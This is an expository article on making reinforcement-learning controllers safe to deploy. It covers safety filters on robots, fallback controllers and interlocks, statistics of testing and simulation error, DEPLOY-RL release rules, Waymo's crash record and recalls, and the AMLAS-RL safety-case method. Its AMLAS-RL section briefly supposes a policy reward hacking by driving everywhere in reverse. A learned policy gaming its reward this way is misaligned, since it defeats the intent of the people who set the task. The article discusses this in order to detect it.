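The guarantee no longer holds when no available action satisfies the inequality. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gives the example of a robot coasting towards an obstacle too fast to brake in time. For moving machines, the barrier therefore has to account for speed as well as position.

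### Filters on real robots

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier-function filter on a Unitree H1 humanoid. They had trained its walking policy with a method that discourages limit violations by ending training runs early. On the real robot, the policy still broke a limit 10.04 times a second. Most violations involved torque limits, which the training had covered.

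The filter reduced the total to 0.80 violations a second, all caused by joints moving too fast. In simulation, it eliminated violations. The difference fits the theory, because the researchers' model of the robot was imperfect. The mass in the manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers had corrected it only approximately. Each run lasted about a minute, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures.

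A filter protects only what its constraints cover. In a simulated test at high speed, the unfiltered humanoid typically ran for 2.59 seconds before it broke a safety limit. With the filter, it broke none and lasted 3.10 seconds, but every run ended in a fall. The filter protected the robot's joints, but it wouldn't have protected a person standing nearby from the robot falling on them.

Some filters learn from experience what is dangerous, so they don't need an exact model, but they lose the formal guarantee. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained such a filter to stop a robot hand from dropping objects. They tested it over 4,800 target positions with a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck. One of the two policies received the object's position from motion-capture cameras, and the other used only a depth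 camera on the wrist.

| Real system | Violation counted | Without filter | With filter | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Limits broken per second | 10.04 | 0.80 | not given | not given |
| Hand, motion capture | Drops in 1,200 attempts | 16 | 4 | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Hand, wrist camera | Drops in 1,200 attempts | 88 | 46 | 71.8% | 66.7% |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops but caused 44 missed targets. That is a good trade for fragile objects such as wineglasses, but perhaps not for objects that can survive a fall. The wrist-camera policy still dropped the wineglass in 40 of 300 attempts with the filter, compared with 51 without it.

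Other filters can make tasks take longer. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that real robots completed about 80% of their tasks with or without a filter that slows them near people, but took longer with it. In 180 runs with a wheeled robot, *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) found fewer collisions with filtering, but sometimes more runs that exceeded the time limit.

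A filter may have almost no effect when the policy is already within the limits. Muraccioli and colleagues found that, on a Kinova robot arm making ordinary movements, any deviation the filter caused was within half a millimetre.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

A monitor can also take control away from the policy altogether, rather than correct individual actions. This design is called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The fallback can be much less capable than the policy because it only has to keep the plant safe. The ETA Research Factory used its existing rule-based controller as the fallback.

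The handover to the fallback controller has to start before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose a heating system's water must stay below 90 °C. At that temperature, a mechanical cut-out stops the burner until a technician resets it. At full power the water warms by 2 °C a minute. The thermometer's reading is one minute old, the monitor checks it every 30 seconds, and switching controllers takes 15 seconds. The fallback turns off the burner, but hot metal keeps warming the water for two more minutes, at a rate that falls steadily to zero.

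If the monitor waits for a reading of 90 °C, the water is already at 92 °C. It can warm by another 1 °C before the next check, 0.5 °C during the switch and 2 °C after the burner goes off, for a peak of 95.5 °C. The cut-out would have stopped the burner long before. To stay below the limit, the monitor has to trigger at

$$T_{\text{trigger}} < T_{\text{limit}}-v\left(t_{\text{sensor}}+t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{switch}}+\tfrac{1}{2}t_{\text{stop}}\right)-e$$

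where $v$ is the rate of warming, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the fallback needs to stop the rise, and $e$ is the largest error in the reading. The half reflects the falling rate of warming after the burner goes off. With an error of 0.5 °C, the trigger has to be below 90 − 2 × 2.75 − 0.5 = 84 °C.

The trigger has to be based on the fastest possible rate of warming rather than the usual rate. If the factory suddenly stops drawing heat and the water warms by 3 °C a minute, the temperature can peak at almost 93 °C with the same trigger. A lower trigger is safer but reduces performance, because the policy can't use the hottest part of the range.

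The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back to the policy. If it does so at 83.9 °C, the policy may heat the water straight back to the trigger temperature, and control will switch every few minutes. Requiring the water to cool to 78 °C first would prevent this.

This method requires the engineer to know every delay, the fastest possible approach to the limit, and the states from which the fallback can recover. It then guarantees that the plant stays within its limits as long as the monitor switches to the fallback while recovery is still possible. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the size of this recoverable region restricts how freely the learned controller can operate. A stuck thermometer, an unexpected disturbance or a broken fallback voids the guarantee.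 A new hazard can also void it. For example, turning off the burner prevents overheating, but the pipes could burst if it stays off through a freezing night.

Some monitors respond to a policy's record of violations rather than to immediate danger. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe has fixed rules for withdrawing a policy's control of a unit once the measured violation rate reaches 60%, and it keeps a rule-based controller. That threshold is much too lenient to protect against a fast fault. The policy has run only in "shadow mode", which logs its commands without carrying them out, so there is no evidence yet of how well these safeguards work in an occupied hotel.

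### Interlocks and human override

An interlock is a simple device that blocks or stops equipment at a fixed limit, whatever the controller commands, such as the heating system's mechanical cut-out. In Muraccioli and colleagues' tests, the Kinova arm's built-in protection shut the arm down when the unfiltered policy moved a joint past its limit. To design an interlock, an engineer has to know a safe limit and a safe way to stop the equipment. The interlock then works even if the policy, its monitor and their computer all fail, but not if its own sensor or switch is broken.

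The cut-out's value depends on how independent it is of the monitor. Suppose each device fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail about once in a million times. But if 5% of each device's failures come from a thermometer they share, both will fail about once in 20,000 times.

Installing two copies of the same program doesn't protect against software faults, because both copies share them. *GURU* (2026) reports that these shared faults are the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

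Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. Cutting power to a heater is usually safe for a while, but a walking humanoid robot falls over if it loses power. Where an abrupt stop could cause harm, the monitor should act first, and the interlock should trip only as a last resort.

A human operator can respond to problems that nobody put into a rule, such as a strange smell or a leaking pipe. To rely on this, a company needs to know how long a person takes to notice the problem, understand it and act. It also needs a manual control that works when the policy's computer fails. Even then, the person may still make the wrong decision. The operators at Yokkaichi couldn't always tell whether an unfamiliar valve movement was a fault, and OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert.

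An override can also remove protection. The hotel system's rules allow an operator to put a policy in control before it passes the automatic test. The designer therefore has to decide which safeguards a person may switch off.

A safety filter can override a human driver. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter changed a test driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to keep the car on a race track. This helps when the driver has misjudged a bend, but if the filter has the wrong position for the track's edge, the driver needs a way to override it.

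### When a safeguard hides a poor policy

A plant with a bad policy can still have a perfect safety record because its fallback controller keeps taking over. But each handover is another chance for the safeguard to fail. If one handover in 1,000 fails, there will be a failure about every 83 years with a policy that needs one handover a month, and about every 100 days with a policy that needs ten a day.

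The operator should record how often the safeguard intervenes, how long each intervention lasts and how much it changes the policy's action. More frequent interventions may mean that the plant has changed or that the policy was never suitable. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that a filter that intervenes persistently can take a system far from its intended behaviour, because the filter gives the safety limits priority over the task.

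Training a policy with a safety filter can teach it to rely on the filter. Suppose the boiler policy proposes 4 megawatts and the filter reduces this to 1.4. The tank stays safe, and the program records a good reward for proposing 4 megawatts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Because the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, they all earn the same reward, and the policy can't learn which were worse.

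A policy trained with a safety filter can fail badly without it. In Gadipudi and colleagues' simulations, robots trained with a common actor-critic algorithm and a filter collided in 98% of runs after the researchers removed the filter. Penalising blocked actions may not be enough to prevent this. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), programs trained with a shield to play a snake game did worse without the shield than a program trained without one, even when every blocked action carried a 100-point penalty.

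Training can reduce a policy's dependence on a safety filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained with both a filter and a reward for safer actions, and report that a real humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues tried this method on simulated teams of three robots that could sense only their surroundings, and found collisions in up to 44% of runs. Their own method learns from the actions the filter carried out and from examples of its corrections in near-collisions. Under the same sensing conditions, it had no collisions in 1,800 runs with one or three robots, but when the robots could observe the whole scene, up to 8.3% of its runs had a collision.

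An operator can instead keep the filter permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found in simulation that a policy trained and run with a valid filter had no violations and earned at least as much reward as policies trained by other methods. With an approximate filter, some violations remained. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses that a policy must run with the filter it was trained with, because it has learned to work with that filter. If an engineer replaces the filter or relaxes its limits, the policy needs testing again, even though its weights haven't changed.

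## Testing before release

Before releasing a policy, an operator needs to know how often it will fail with its filter and fallback controller in place. A decent policy seldom fails during a test, so the operator usually has to judge it from tests with no failures.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the boiler policy runs through 300 simulated winter weeks without a heat shortage. If each week has a probability $p$ of a shortage, the probability of $n$ clean weeks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

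$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 300 weeks therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1% a week. With 20 winter weeks a year, a rate just under that would still mean a shortage about every five years. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs, and a single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The formula assumes independent runs under the conditions the policy will meet in use. If all 300 weeks are copies of one mild January with slightly different sensor noise, they are closer to one test than to 300. Testing many policies also weakens the result. A policy that fails in 1% of weeks has a 5% chance of completing 300 weeks without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

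*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. On American roads, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

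Rates of less serious events can be tested with much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does no worse. Developers can therefore measure injury rates long before death rates, but they can't assume that both will fall together. Miles driven with an old software version are good evidence about a new one only if the update made nothing worse.

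### Making rare failures common

A simulator can produce dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, and engineers can then correct the estimated crash rate for the difference. Suppose a car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test hits it in a tenth of those cases. A million ordinary simulated trips would produce about ten crashes. If the simulator makes the car ahead brake hard on half of all trips, 1,000 trips would produce about 50. Engineers then count each crash as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, because hard braking is that much rarer in reality than in the simulation. The 50 crashes count as 0.01 of a crash in 1,000 trips, which is the same rate of one per 100,000 trips.

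This is importance sampling, and the hard part is choosing which events to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make that choice. Most of the time the simulated cars drove as real drivers do, but at selected moments one would make a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. Most moments in traffic can't lead to a crash, so the program learns nothing from them, and the researchers removed them from the training data. In a related task, where the eight nearest cars learned to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data failed to learn.

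On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from about one in 6 million runs to one in 300. When each crash was weighted to count as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash on average, the estimated rates matched those from ordinary traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual traffic of this kind.

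Feng and colleagues checked the fast method against the slow one, their simulation of ordinary traffic. The results matched, but that doesn't show that either method matches real roads. If the simulation has half as much hard braking as real traffic, both methods will underestimate crashes that involve hard braking. Importance sampling can also miss any failure that the modified traffic never causes.

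Engineers who only want to find faults can skip the weighting and let an optimiser search for conditions that make the policy fail. The failures it finds help them repair the policy, but don't show how often those conditions occur in use. If the search finds no failures, the policy may still have some that the search missed.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that supports release decisions by searching for the boundary between conditions that a policy can and can't handle. After each simulated run, the program updates a statistical model of the policy's performance. It then picks new conditions based on how close the policy seems to failing, how uncertain the model's predictions are, and how likely the conditions are in actual use. The search took 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for a similar search that ignored how likely the conditions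 were.

### Why more simulation can't remove simulator error

Suppose the probabilities of the next state in the simulator differ from the real ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation, the measure used in the simulation lemma. An engineer can picture a simulated run and a real one side by side, sharing as much of their randomness as possible. At each step, the two separate with a probability of at most $\delta$, so over $T$ steps the chance that they separate at all is at most $T\delta$. One run can fail while the other succeeds only if they have separated, which gives

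$$|P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure})-P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure})|\le T\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the simulated and real failure rates can differ by as much as 0.1. A million simulated runs without a failure would limit the simulated failure rate to three in a million, but the policy could still fail in almost one real run in ten. A billion such runs would lower the limit on the simulated rate without changing how often the policy could fail in reality.

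This is the worst case, and many simulator errors never cause a failure. But ruling out the worst case by measurement alone takes a lot of real data. To keep the difference below one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, $\delta$ must be below one in 10 million. If the error is a sudden event that the simulator lacks, such as a pump seizing, ruling it out at that rate takes about 30 million real steps in which the event never happens. That is 30,000 real runs, as many as the operator would need to test the failure rate without a simulator.

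A simulator reduces the need for real testing when engineers have reason to trust it in conditions they haven't measured. For example, energy balances hold in January as well as in April, and a small error in a large tank's temperature tends to fade.

### Judging a simulator for one use

Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on the decision. If the boiler's simulator overestimates every electricity bill by 8%, it can still show which of two policies is cheaper. To decide whether the water will stay below 90 °C, the operator needs to know how accurately the simulator predicts the peak temperature after the factory suddenly stops drawing heat. If the simulated peak is 84 °C and the largest error in comparable real tests is 2 °C, the margin looks adequate. If the largest error is 7 °C, the margin looks too small, because the real peak could reach 91 °C.

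The operator should write down the decision, the quantity that matters, the operating domain and the largest acceptable error before comparing the simulator with real data. Setting the acceptable error afterwards makes it tempting to choose one the simulator already meets. The data should come from periods engineers didn't use for calibration and include the kinds of action the learned policy takes. At the ETA Research Factory, simulated energy totals were within 6% of the measured totals, but that check didn't cover water temperature, where the policy later did worst.

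Jang and colleagues compared a digital twin of a paper machine with production records they had held back. They checked whether each reading had the right spread of values, whether it changed correctly from minute to minute, and whether the machine responded correctly when a setting suddenly changed. Each check can catch a fault that the others miss. A simulator could produce the right temperatures in a random order, which only the minute-to-minute comparison would reveal. It could also look right in steady operation, because the old controller holds everything near its target, yet respond wrongly when a new policy moves a valve. The researchers don't report how large the remaining errors were.

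### Evaluating a policy from logs

If an operator has logs but no credible simulator, importance weighting, which YouTube used to correct its training data, can also estimate how a new policy would have performed. The method multiplies each recorded run's return by the ratios for all its actions:

$$\hat{J}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

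Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\beta$ is the old controller and $G_i$ is the return of run $i$. The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

Suppose the old controller chose between two boiler settings with equal odds, and the new policy chooses one of them 75% of the time. Each step then multiplies a run's weight by 1.5 or 0.5. After 20 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.06, while about 13 runs in 10,000 have weights above 100 and have a large effect on the estimate. By a standard approximation, 10,000 runs of the old controller give an estimate about as precise as 115 runs of the new policy would. Capping the weights reduces the noise but makes the estimate wrong on average.

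Many plants' logs don't suit this method. A PID controller always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so its logs contain no alternative actions to weight. The operator then has to rely on a model to predict what other actions would have done.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the logs before training a policy on them. If they contain too few examples of the relevant actions, engineers should only estimate the value of candidate policies, and report a range instead of a single figure. If the data is adequate, the engineers train a policy and calculate how far, at most, its return could fall below the best possible. They release it only if that shortfall is acceptably small. The check covers only return, so a policy could pass and still overheat a tank if the reward penalizes the damage too lightly.

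A retailer can often test an inventory policy without the weights, because it can replay past demand under any ordering rule. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to write candidate rules, replays each one on past records, and considers the confidence interval around each result before choosing a rule. The interval matters because a rule that earned 5% more than the current one in replay, give or take 8%, may be no better.

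### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the existing controller stays in charge while the policy only proposes actions, so operators can check for missing readings, late responses and strange commands without risking the plant. But they can't see where a series of the policy's own actions would lead. Suppose the boiler policy proposes charging the tank at 5 a.m., but the old controller leaves the boiler off. At 6 a.m. the tank is nearly empty, and the log records the policy's response to a situation that its own actions would normally have prevented.

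Staged release puts the policy in control of a small part of the system first, as Zhan and colleagues did with their cooling units. This limits the harm from a fault, but only if each stage lasts long enough to reveal it. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 machine-hours. A one-week trial on ten machines has an 85% chance of missing it. If the operator then releases the policy to 1,000 machines, the fault will appear about 17 times in the following week. The operator would have to run the ten machines for about 18 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault before the wider release.

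The first stage should also include difficult conditions, such as the oldest boiler in winter. Before each stage, the operator should decide which results would stop the release.

### DEPLOY-RL and the decision to release

DEPLOY-RL turns test results into one of three decisions about a policy: Deploy, No-Deploy or Abstain. If the decision is Abstain, the plant uses a conventional controller. Before testing, the operator writes a "deployment contract", which specifies the conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure rate, the highest acceptable risk of a wrong release and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were difficult. The limits were a 5% failure rate and a 10% risk of a wrong release.

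Jang and colleagues score each simulated run from the rate of limit violations, a measure of the worst outcomes and the time the process takes to recover:

$$f = 1-\left(0.5\,v+0.3\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05}+0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right)$$

$H$ is the length of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. A violation rate of 20% alone lowers the score by only 0.1, so a run can break limits and still pass. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of runs under the contract's conditions.

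The boundary search described earlier produces a summary of the policy's weak points, and a neural network converts this summary into a predicted risk $\hat{p}$ between 0 and 1. To find out how far to trust the network, the researchers apply it to 500 calibration policies that it didn't see in training. They test each of these policies in fresh simulated conditions and label it unsafe ($y=1$) or safe ($y=0$). The network's error on a policy is $\max(0,\,y-\hat{p})$, which counts only underestimates of risk. The 451st smallest of the 500 errors, $q$, becomes a safety margin for every new policy:

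$$\text{Decision}=\begin{cases}\text{Deploy} & \text{if } \hat{p}+q\le 0.05\\ \text{No-Deploy} & \text{if } \hat{p}>0.05\\ \text{Abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule can release an unsafe policy only if the network's error on that policy is at least 0.95, which is larger than $q$. A new policy from the same source as the calibration policies has an error larger than $q$ at most 10% of the time, so the probability that such a policy is both unsafe and released is at most 10%.

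This guarantee covers all policies that go through the procedure, not only those released. If the rule releases half of them, up to 20% of the released policies could be unsafe. When fewer than 10% of a developer's policies are unsafe, releasing all of them would also meet the guarantee. When more are unsafe, the rule releases nothing unless the margin $q$ is at most 0.05. That requires the network to give a risk of at least 95% to all but 49 of the unsafe calibration policies.

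The proof also needs four assumptions. The runs used for labels must be separate from those used in the boundary search and in training the network. The network must stay fixed during calibration, and the highest acceptable failure rate must be below 50%. Finally, the new policy must be exchangeable with the calibration policies, meaning that it comes from the same process and nobody has singled it out. A company that trains 30 policies and submits the one with the highest return breaks this assumption. Jang and colleagues made their calibration policies from 18 combinations of training settings with 28 random starting points each, which they describe as a practical approximation.

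They tested the method on the paper-machine twin and on Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical plant used as a public benchmark since 1993. The paper machine had 18 sensors and three actuators, and each run lasted eight simulated hours. The policy had to keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%, despite sensor noise, delays and drift. The chemical plant had 52 measured variables, 12 controls and 21 kinds of disturbance, and each run lasted 48 simulated hours.

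The table shows averages over the two processes for DEPLOY-RL and six of the 14 methods the researchers compared it with. A false go is a released policy that turns out to be unsafe, and coverage is the share of policies that receive a definite decision.

| Method | False goes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no release check | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
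| Recovery RL, a safe-training method | 10.6% | 85.2% |
| Search for failures plus a release rule | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Several networks plus a release rule | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

The 4.4% is a measured result, not the guaranteed limit, and is the average of 3.7% for the paper machine and 5.1% for the chemical plant. With the methods adjusted to the same 85% coverage, DEPLOY-RL had 4.8% false goes. The paper's text gives 8.2% to 14.2% for other methods, but its table includes one at 7.2%, so DEPLOY-RL's lead over the next-best method is smaller than the text suggests. Removing the option to abstain raised false goes to 16.4%, more than removing any other part did.

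Abstaining isn't automatically safe either. The fallback is a form of robust predictive control with tighter limits, and the standard form had more than twice as many false goes as DEPLOY-RL, so an operator should test the fallback against the same contract.

The rate of false goes rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. Applying the method to a process it had not been calibrated on gave a false-go rate of 12% to 15%. Jang and colleagues ran every test in simulation and state that the guarantee holds only relative to the simulator. They recommend checking the digital twin against the plant, recalibrating regularly and running the policy in shadow mode.

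The method also takes more simulation runs than 152 per policy, because the network needs 200 training policies as well as the 500 for calibration. If each calibration policy gets 500 test runs, as the paper's discussion of label accuracy implies, the labels alone take 250,000 runs. That may be practical for a fast simulator of a paper machine, but not for one that takes an hour per run.

### Driverless cars on public roads

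Driverless cars have the largest public safety record of any commercial system in this field, though developers don't train them by reinforcement learning alone. Waymo's software, for example, combines predictions of what other road users will do with features that engineers designed for particular situations. Waymo's safety record is therefore evidence about the whole product, including its sensors, maps and limits on where the cars may drive.

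By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance there. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement.

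Deaths alone are still too rare to show much about safety. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles they considered necessary. Waymo also changed its software many times as it accumulated its miles.

The company's figures have some outside support. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but more in Austin. An average over several cities can therefore hide one where the cars do worse. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on roads mapped in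 advance, so the results may not apply to other roads.

Almost all of this evidence comes from after release. Feng and colleagues describe how developers usually combine simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving on public roads before release. Waymo also uses the world model described earlier. The crash figures measure how the cars performed on the road, but not how well the simulations had predicted that performance.

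A recall in December 2025 shows how a fault can get through testing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explains that its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing only the feature or only the new prediction software could easily have missed the fault.

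Waymo had released the software widely by mid-September. It detected the first known case on 22 September while monitoring cars on the road, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo validated a correction and released it in steps between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's update may not have fixed the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, because most known violations happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The investigation is still open, and the later violations may have a different cause. But if the same fault remained, Waymo's validation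 of the update missed it too.

Waymo has also had to correct how its cars behave in freeway construction zones more than once. The company began installing a software fix on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of NHTSA's recall data. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted its cars' operating domain on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company had stopped freeway driving nationwide. None of the 11 cases caused a collision, so comparing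 crash rates would not have revealed the problem.

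## Safety cases, standards and law

Test results support a decision to release a policy only if someone explains what the tests cover and why that is enough. A safety case puts this explanation in writing, so that a customer, insurer or regulator can check it for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI.

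### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the water in this heating system stays below 90 °C". It then gives an argument for the claim and evidence for each step of the argument.

Suppose the heating system from earlier has a monitor set to 83 °C. At that reading, the monitor switches control to the fallback controller, which turns off the burner whatever the policy commands. The water can warm by another 5.5 °C before its temperature stops rising, and the thermometer may read 0.5 °C too low, so the peak is at most 89 °C. The evidence for this limit would include measurements of each delay, a calibration record for the thermometer and tests of the burner's shut-off, but not the policy's return in simulation.

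The claim can be false even if all of this evidence is correct. The 5.5 °C figure is based on the assumption that the water warms by at most 2 °C a minute, but it can warm faster if the factory suddenly stops drawing heat. Because this assumption is written in the argument, a reviewer who knows the factory can find the gap. The engineer then has to lower the monitor's setting or make sudden stops impossible.

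The argument is simple because turning off a burner reliably prevents the harm. A vehicle driving among obstacles may have no equivalent safe action, so its safety case has to cover how the learned policy behaves.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

The University of York's AMLAS method helps engineers build safety cases for components trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. On the way it may meet an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

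Stage 1, scoping, describes where the system will operate and sets the safety requirements for the learned component. A hazard study found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. The researchers set three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches its goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
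- SR3: it hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

In Stage 2, engineers translate these requirements into a form they can use for training and testing. For a supervised component such as an object detector, a requirement might become a limit on how many objects it misses. The delivery vehicle's requirements needed no translation, because the policy controls the whole vehicle.

Requirements for a policy usually have to cover sequences of actions. A single step in an unsafe zone does little harm, but a vehicle that stays for 21 steps breaks SR2. The wording of the requirement also matters, because the hazard study counted total time in all the zones, while SR2 could be read as limiting each visit separately. On that reading, a vehicle that spent 15 steps in each of two zones would satisfy SR2 and still endanger its cargo.

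In the original AMLAS, stage 3 produces datasets. A policy generates its own data as it acts, so AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets with three plans. The training plan had 500 episodes, with all objects placed at random. Each episode ended at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps, twice as many as the energy supply allows, to give the policy time to explore. The internal test plan had 1,000 random trials. A separate team wrote the verification plan and kept it from the developers, so they couldn't tune the policy to pass it. That plan included 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's journeys, from which software calculated the chance of each outcome.

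In stage 4 the developers wrote the reward, trained the policy and ran the internal tests. In stage 5 the verification team ran its own:

| Measure and limit | Internal tests | Random verification trials | Trials near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal (at least 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones (limit of 20) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
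| Hit obstacle (at most 10%) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met all three limits in the random trials, but missed the first two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The vehicle never reached stage 6, which tests the policy inside the complete delivery system and records the sequence of events before each failure. That stage could reveal reward hacking. For example, a vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which might be dangerous for some cargo.

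### What the vehicle example leaves open

The results are weaker evidence for the requirements than they look. With 500 trials, a measured success rate of 60.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 65%, so it doesn't establish that the rate is at least 60%. SR2 limits the number of steps each mission can spend in unsafe zones, but the researchers report only averages. If 70% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and 30% spent 40, the average would be 15.5, but 30% of missions would break the limit.

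The requirements are also lenient. About 8% of the internal test missions ended in a collision, so roughly another 32% ran out of energy. A warehouse would have little use for a vehicle that runs out of energy on about a third of its trips.

The printed formulas contain two errors. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, then swaps them in the requirements for the probability model. As printed, the requirements would make the vehicle crash in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The low collision rate suggests that the researchers' software doesn't contain the reward error. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to check the program as well as the document.

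Imrie and colleagues write that the simulator can capture the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is possible only because the vehicle doesn't exist outside the simulator. The example therefore avoids the problem that probably made the heating policy at the ETA Research Factory fail. The researchers plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. They also describe a 2024 project that produced a safety case for a learned component on a small physical car, but that project applied only three of AMLAS's stages, and only after the component was finished.

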